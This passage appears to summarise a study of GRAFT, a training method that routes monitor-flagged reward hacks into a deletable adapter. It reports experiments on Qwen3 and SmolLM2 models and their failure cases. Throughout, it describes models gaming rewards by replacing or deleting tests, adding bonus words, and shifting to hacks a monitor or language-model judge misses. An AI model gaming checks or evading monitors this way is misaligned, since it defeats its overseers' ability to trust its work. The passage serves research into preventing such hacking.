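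The adapter's effect did not extend to four of the five other prompt versions the team tried. In those four, the model with both adapters hacked about as often as the starting model, and deleting the forget adapter did not reduce hacking. Deleting it also lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points, which suggests that the adapter held some useful skills too.

### Six small environments

To test more kinds of hacks and blind spots, Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million weights, on six simple tasks.

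| Task | Hack | Hacks the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase | Repeat it several times | Copies with other words between them |
| Add two numbers | Add "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Answers without "indeed" |
| Sort a list | Copy the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other text between the numbers |
| Answer questions about objects | Add the same four words | Answers with "indeed" alone |
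| Say which country a city is in | Add the same four words | Answers without "indeed" |
| Answer questions from different people | Add flattering words such as "lovely" | Answers without "beautiful" |

The hack earned a bonus on only half of the prompts, which had some feature the model could learn to recognize. In the addition task, for example, the bonus was available only when the sum exceeded 1,000.

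Penalized models stopped using the flagged hacks but kept hacking in ways the monitor missed. Filtering, which dropped flagged answers from training, had the same result. With both adapters on, GRAFT models hacked but didn't favor the kinds of hacks the monitor missed. With the forget adapter removed, they hacked less than models trained with any other method and did better on the tasks than the starting model.

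These experiments only partly followed the principle that the monitor never changes the reward. The team could not find suitable separate anchor tasks for such a small model, so anchor training used the main task with a penalty of 2 for flagged answers. A fifth of the training answers came from anchor training, which gave the retain adapter some exposure to the penalty.

In another test, the anchor answers came only from prompts where hacking never increased the reward, so no penalty was needed. The released models did not hack, even with 16 ordinary answers for every anchor answer. Penalties failed to eliminate hacking in five of the six tasks, even when half of the training answers came from the anchor prompts. However, practice on those prompts may explain some of GRAFT's improvement on the tasks.

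Removing anchor training reduced task performance in the small environments almost to zero on two tasks and below the starting model's level on a third. Qwen3-8B, however, did about as well without it, solving 77.8% of the puzzles and hacking in 0.4% of its answers. That experiment lasted only 200 steps, and Ward and colleagues suspect that the larger model would also need an anchor in longer training.

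The researchers also made the monitor less reliable, so it flagged only 50%, 25% or 10% of the hacks it had previously caught. GRAFT models hacked less than penalized ones at all three detection rates, and often much less than untreated ones even at 10%, but they often did worse on the tasks.

### Supervised training with a 32B model

GRAFT can also be used when a model learns by imitating recorded examples. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on Terminal Wrench, a collection of multi-turn coding sessions by AI agents. Half the sessions contained reward hacking. The team labeled a random fifth of the hacks and left all other sessions unlabeled, so about 44% of the unlabeled sessions were also hacks. Training on labeled hacks changed only the forget adapter, while training on most unlabeled sessions changed both adapters. A random 1% of the unlabeled sessions, including any hacks among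 them, served as anchor data.

They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with exploitable graders, with and without a prompt to look for exploits instead of solving the task. A second model judged whether each attempt was a hack.

With that prompt, the GRAFT model hacked on none of the tasks. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest sessions each hacked on about 30%, and the control without routing hacked on about 80%. GRAFT also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. The test was a single run of 99 tasks, which is a small sample, so zero hacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

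It is surprising that GRAFT's hacking rate was lower than the filtered model's, because keeping the hacks out of the retain adapter should at best make GRAFT equal to filtering. The retain adapter may have learned to counteract hacking, though the paper does not test this. While the forget adapter was making hacks more likely, honest sessions would have trained the retain adapter to make them less likely, and that effect would remain after the forget adapter was deleted. The lower rate is also not wholly desirable, because the prompt described an authorized security test and the GRAFT model ignored the prompt's instructions and tried to solve the tasks honestly.

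Without the prompt, the methods were harder to tell apart. Models trained on all the data still hacked noticeably. So did models trained on everything except the labeled hacks, because four-fifths of the hacks had no label. Every other method held the hacking rate below roughly 5%, including inoculation prompts, an inoculation adapter, gradient ascent on the labeled hacks, and the control without routing. The control also solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did.

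GRAFT did better overall than the closest comparison, the inoculation adapter trained on the labeled hacks. This suggests that it helps to let the bad adapter keep learning alongside the good one.

### Why unflagged hacks also disappeared

GRAFT most likely gets better results than filtering because the forget adapter is present while the model practices. The retain adapter learns nothing from flagged answers, but this doesn't explain the difference, since filtering also prevents learning from them and failed in the small environments. Ward and colleagues propose three ways the forget adapter's presence could reduce what the retain adapter learns from hacks the monitor misses.

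The model may stop looking for other hacks once it has one that works. Suppose Qwen3-8B gives 16 answers to a puzzle, 15 with a replaced test and one with the number check deleted, all earning full reward. In GRAFT, the answer that deleted the check is the only unflagged one, so it is compared with an average of only itself. Its advantage is therefore zero, and training doesn't encourage the model to delete the check again. If flagged answers were penalized instead, only that answer would keep its full reward, and its advantage would be about +3.9. This explanation fits the puzzle experiment, where deleting the check never became common. It cannot explain the supervised experiment, where the examples were fixed in advance, or the small environments in which the model kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training.

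The forget adapter may also act as an inoculation. If learning from flagged hacks also makes unflagged hacks more likely, training on the unflagged ones changes all the weights less. This could happen in either kind of training. But the frozen inoculation adapter should have provided the same protection in the supervised experiment, and it did worse than GRAFT.

The third possibility, absorption, concerns how an update is divided between the adapters rather than how large it is. An unflagged hack can change both adapters, but it may mainly strengthen features that the forget adapter already has. This could also explain results from both kinds of training. The evidence for it is weak, because gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the two adapters in exploratory tests on small tasks.

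### Where GRAFT fails

Models trained with GRAFT often learn the main task less well than models trained with a penalty. Honest answers update both adapters, so part of what the model learns from them can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed.

The model can also start producing only hacks, leaving no honest answers to learn from. This happened in a harder version of the sorting task, where the team removed an instruction that had helped the model recognize when copying the list would earn no reward. The model then copied the list every time. GRAFT could not correct this because it leaves the reward for hacking in place. A penalty was slightly better at teaching the model to sort, because the model no longer gained from copies that were flagged.

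What the forget adapter learns does not always extend to the hacks the monitor misses. GRAFT was tested on three tasks with the monitor's blind spot reversed, so that the monitor missed the hacks it had caught and caught those it had missed. GRAFT still worked in two of them, but in the addition task the released model hacked about 60% of the time. The method seems to depend on flagged hacks being common enough, and similar enough to the missed ones, for the forget adapter to learn what they share.

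Ward and colleagues suggest combining penalties with routing. A developer with several monitors could use the most reliable ones for penalties and the rest for routing. Another option is to penalize flagged answers only in anchor training, as in the small environments.

### How far the comparison goes

The team chose environments and monitors that made penalties fail. In the small environments, they adjusted the hacks until ordinary training produced mostly flagged hacks and a penalty shifted the model to unflagged ones. The team did not adjust the hacks to favor GRAFT, but GRAFT benefits when flagged hacks dominate, because the forget adapter then has plenty to learn from. The experiments show that GRAFT can succeed where a penalty fails, but not how often a developer would face such a situation.

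The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple programs with fixed blind spots. Most developers would use a language model as the judge, and its errors are less predictable. When Wong and colleagues used a judge's verdicts as a penalty, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and such explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss the hack. GRAFT removes the reward for fooling the judge, but an unflagged hack still updates the retain adapter. False alarms are also a concern, because an honest answer flagged by mistake would train only the adapter that the developer later deletes. Ward and colleagues report no experiments on false alarms or on using a language model judge in reinforcement learning.

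All the reinforcement learning tasks required a single answer, and the largest model trained this way had 8 billion weights. The experiment on a 32-billion-weight model used more realistic tasks but had only one training run per method. Its labels were also missing at random rather than systematically.

Training with GRAFT takes little extra compute. The adapters are small, and the models usually reached their final reward in about as many steps as with ordinary training. In some small environments, however, hacking in the released model fell only after the reward had stopped rising, so a developer would have to train for longer.

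Nobody has tested how quickly a GRAFT model relearns to hack after its adapter is deleted. The team could train the released model on the puzzles again without a monitor, count the steps until it hacks as often as an untreated model, and compare that count with the count for the model trained only on the anchor task. They also did not try a fine-tuning attack. The strongest test of what remained latent was the prompt that asked Qwen3-32B for exploits, which changed only the model's input, not its weights.

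### Routing without labels

GRAFT needs a monitor that recognizes at least some hacks. A 2026 blog post mentioned by Ward and colleagues describes an attempt to do without one, using Qwen3-4B on a smaller version of Wong and colleagues' coding task. The experimenter wrote a cheating and an honest solution to each of about 20 problems, then averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between each pair to find a direction that should correspond to hacking.

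The original plan was to use this direction in place of the monitor's labels. It seemed to work in an early test, but so did a direction that separated text about vampires from text about werewolves. Both seemed to work because the experimenter had added cheating answers from another source to speed up training, and almost any meaningful direction could distinguish these from the model's own. When all the answers came from the model itself, the direction was too imprecise to sort them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best version without labels scored 0.45, compared with 0.69 for one fitted to the true labels.

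The experimenter then stopped sorting answers and used the direction only to set the starting weights of two adapters, so that one leaned toward hacking and the other away from it. Every answer could update both adapters, but the experimenter hoped that hacks would mainly change the first. The trained model hacked in 52.9% of its answers with both adapters and 19.5% after the first was deleted, a reduction of about 63%. It solved 17.2% of the problems honestly.

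A control makes it less clear how much the direction contributed. When the two starting points were swapped, the model still hacked in only about 22% of its answers after the deletion and solved 15% of the problems. Much of the reduction may have come from deleting half of the newly trained weights, which also lowered hacking in GRAFT's control without routing. The run lasted only 30 steps, and the test used 32 problems. The run also used low-rank adapters, which had separated hacking less cleanly in Ward and colleagues' own trials.
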